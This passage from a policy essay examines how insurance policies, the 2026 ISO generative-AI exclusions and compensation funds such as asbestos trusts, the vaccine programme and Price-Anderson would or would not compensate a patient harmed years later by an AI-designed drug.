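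If the design company bought occurrence policies every year until 2035, one of them might pay in 2050. The patient would first have to establish when the injury happened. In asbestos cases, some US courts chose the years of exposure, which here would mean the 2033 policy. Others chose the year the disease appeared, which here would be 2049, when the company would have no policy. In Keene v. INA (1981), a federal appeals court held that every policy from the first exposure until the disease appeared could apply, which would let the patient claim on the policies for 2033, 2034 and 2035. Someone would still have to find the policies, and earlier claimants might have used up the money.

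Claims-made policies would pay nothing, because the company would have no policy in 2050. A closing firm can buy extra time to report claims, but often only a few years, and this patient would need 15. A manufacturer still in business would have a policy for 2050, but its insurer could have excluded the drug after the first worrying study in 2040. Claims-made policies are common for drugs, partly because they protect insurers from claims that arrive decades later.

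### The AI exclusions of 2026

Most liability policies used to cover losses involving AI because nothing in them excluded it, an arrangement insurance lawyers call "silent AI". That began to change in January 2026, when the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. As Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?*, one of them removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI.

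*ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a narrower version of the exclusion that applies to products and completed work. By April, Chubb, Travelers, AIG and two other large insurers had filed to adopt the ISO wording or their own equivalents. By the middle of the year, a review of state filings had found 2,369 exclusion records in 49 states, though that figure does not show how many businesses have lost cover.

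The ISO wording defines generative AI as a machine-learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses. A language model that proposes a molecule fits this definition, but it is less clear whether a toxicity score is a "response". The words "arising out of" could cause a larger dispute, because US courts often read them as requiring only a loose causal connection. An insurer could argue that harm from a drug chosen with AI in 2027 meets that test, even after years of human trials. The head of the insurance broker Marsh warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty", as Saini (2026) reported in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*.

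A design record showing that a model's error led to the drug could be the patient's best evidence, but because of the exclusions it could also help the insurer refuse to pay. This would give the design company one more reason not to keep the record. Under an occurrence policy, the wording from the year of the injury still applies, so an exclusion the company accepted in 2033 could defeat the claim in 2050.

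Replacement cover is scarce. In August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that contractors had no product from a state-licensed ("admitted") insurer to fill the gap. Some specialist cover exists, including a liability product from Munich Re and its subsidiary HSB (*Acting with AI*, 2026). Many businesses may not have an exclusion yet, since *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) found that most insurers' policies still don't mention AI.

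We found no insurance made specifically for AI-enabled biology. NTI has urged insurers, lawyers and biosecurity specialists to work out which policy would pay when harm crosses borders or surfaces late. Large drug companies usually buy specialist product cover, so the new exclusions probably matter most to small design companies, contract laboratories and makers of chemicals and materials.

### Four compensation funds

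Where lawsuits could not reliably deliver compensation, governments and courts have sometimes set up funds.

| Fund | Who pays | What the claimant must prove | What it pays | Late claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US asbestos trusts | Bankrupt asbestos firms and their insurers | A listed disease and exposure to the firm's product | A percentage of a set value | Open to future victims, usually for about three years after diagnosis |
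| US Vaccine Injury Compensation Program | A tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease prevented | A listed injury within a set time, or causation | Medical costs, lost earnings and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering | Three years from the first symptom |
| US Price-Anderson nuclear scheme | Reactor owners | Causation, but not fault after an officially declared major accident | Damages from a pool of about $16 billion | Three years from discovery after such an accident |
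| UK Infected Blood Compensation Scheme | Taxpayers | Infection through National Health Service treatment, or a close relationship with a victim | Set amounts, over £2 million for many people with HIV | Until March 2031, or six years from a later diagnosis |

Asbestos trusts began with Johns-Manville, which went bankrupt in 1982. Its trust opened in 1988, offered victims full value and ran short of cash within about two years. In 1994 Congress added an improved version to the Bankruptcy Code as section 524(g), which lets a court send all present and future asbestos claims against a firm to a trust if 75% of the voting claimants agree and someone represents the people who are not yet ill. To leave money for future claimants, the Manville trust has in recent years paid 5.1% of a claim's set value, which is $17,850 for a mesothelioma claim valued at $350,000. Victims can claim from several trusts.

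Section 524(g) covers only asbestos. Bankrupt firms have created funds for other products, as Dow Corning did for breast implants, but that fund stopped taking claims in 2019. The Supreme Court made such funds harder to finance in 2024, when it refused to let a bankruptcy plan protect the owners of the opioid maker Purdue Pharma from lawsuits without the claimants' consent. Owners often contribute in return for that protection. A trust also depends on victims coming forward while the firm still has money, and nobody would have made a claim against the design company by 2035.

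The vaccine programme handles uncertain causation better. If the injury is on an official table and appeared within the listed time, the claimant does not have to prove that the vaccine caused it. Hilbert reports that about 60% of awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding on causation. But the programme's time limit is harsh on people with slow diseases. Melissa Cloer had her first symptom of multiple sclerosis in 1997, after a hepatitis B vaccination. She learned of a possible link years later and claimed in 2005. A federal appeals court ruled in 2011 that the three-year limit had started with the symptom, whatever she or her doctors knew about its cause.

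Under the Price-Anderson Act, each nuclear site carries $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the large reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, so each has a financial interest in the others' safety. Claimants still have to prove that the accident caused their harm. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, courts rejected the test cases of people who blamed radiation for their cancers, because their experts could not show that the doses had been high enough.

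British victims of infected blood waited about four decades for full compensation. Parliament set up a compensation scheme in 2024, and the government budgeted £11.8 billion for it. Blood tests can identify HIV and hepatitis, so the scheme can often decide claims without a dispute over what caused the disease. A fund for people with a common cancer would not have that advantage.

### Article 8(5) and the proposals for AI

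Article 8(5) of the European Union directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes, or use existing ones, for people harmed by defective products who can't get compensation because the liable firms are insolvent or no longer exist, or because no firm can be held liable under the directive. The last condition seems wide enough to include a patient whose 25-year time limit has expired, or one who lost in court because nobody could have discovered the defect. The money should "preferably" not come from public revenue. States don't have to offer a scheme, so a patient's chances of compensation could depend on the country.

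Britain has a working model, although the directive does not apply there. Since 2014 it has paid mesothelioma victims who cannot trace a former employer or its insurer, using a levy on the insurers that now sell employers' liability cover. Germany instead requires firms that sell medicines to have €120 million of cover per drug, through insurance or a bank guarantee. This rule applies to the seller, so it would not apply to a design company.

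Proposals for AI draw on the same models. Hilbert suggests a tax like the one on vaccines or a compulsory pool like the nuclear one, to supplement lawsuits when several firms built a system. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, proposes requiring the largest AI developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through an insurer they own jointly. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, would leave out routine risks, reasoning that customers already punish firms for dangerous products, so compulsory insurance adds less.

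That reasoning is weak for a cancer with a 16-year latency, because customers cannot avoid a danger that nobody has noticed. Trout's scheme would therefore leave out the patient in the invented case, whose disease is neither a catastrophe nor something the market would have prevented.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) finds considerable academic support for compensating victims of AI without proof of fault, but much less for making the state pay the whole cost. If the state did, firms would keep the profits while taxpayers covered the losses, and governments might compete to regulate less.

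### Objections

The usual objection is that firms take less care when someone else pays. Shavell's model supports this where insurers can't see how careful a firm is, because compulsory full insurance could then leave a firm taking less care than if it were uninsured and risked its own assets. An insurer that could check whether a design company followed up its toxicity warnings could charge careless companies more. A premium due in 2027 gives a firm some reason to be careful even if it expects to have closed by 2050. A fund could also sue any solvent firm to recover what it paid, as France's asbestos fund does.

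Compulsory cover may also keep small firms out of the market, and Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such rules can exclude firms whose work is worth doing. Insurance is less restrictive than requiring a firm to hold enough money for the worst case. The design company would need roughly $900,000 for the premium, before interest and the insurer's costs, instead of $30 million in the bank. But an insurer may refuse to quote a price for a molecule unlike any it has seen.

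Levies can be unfair to careful firms. If every new drug had 50,000 users and a 3% chance of causing those 30 cancers, a levy of $18 per patient would cover the expected harm. A company whose testing had halved the risk should pay only $9. The vaccine tax doesn't vary with a firm's testing, but a fund could charge less to firms that run extra tests and keep records to prove it.

Finally, a fund that does not require strict proof will pay some people whom the product did not harm. In the earlier study of 50,000 users, researchers found 80 cancers where they expected 50, so the estimated probability that the drug caused any one patient's cancer is 37.5%. Paying all 80 patients $1 million each would cost $80 million for about $30 million of harm. If the fund required a probability above 50%, it would pay nobody. It could instead pay each patient 37.5% of the loss, for a total of $30 million.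 British nuclear workers already receive graduated payments of this kind.
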